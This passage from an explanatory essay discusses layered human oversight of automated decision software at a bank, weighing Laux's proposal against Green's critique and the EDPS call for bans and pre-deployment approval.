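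At the bank, this would mean several layers of checks. The officer reviews the software's results, a colleague decides a sample of the cases again blind, and an outside auditor, replaced every few years, checks both of them. Rejected applicants can appeal. Each layer may catch what the one below it misses. If the bank has to publish the officer's workload and hit rate, it also becomes harder to blame everything on her.

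Laux's proposal deals well with Green's complaint that nobody tests the overseers and that they take the blame for their superiors' choices. It does less about systems that shouldn't exist, because several layers of careful people can still administer an unjust rule. Laux says that his principles don't guarantee risk-free systems, and the EDPS mentions a study suggesting that the principles may fail where an organisation's norms are biased. The EDPS agrees with Green on this point and wants outright bans on systems that violate fundamental rights, as well as public evaluation and approval before deployment to complement human oversight.

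Green wrote his plan for governments, so it is harder to apply to a private bank, which doesn't answer to a city council. A financial regulator could take the council's place, but it would need the power to reject a system before the bank uses it. British regulators, for example, don't currently have that power.
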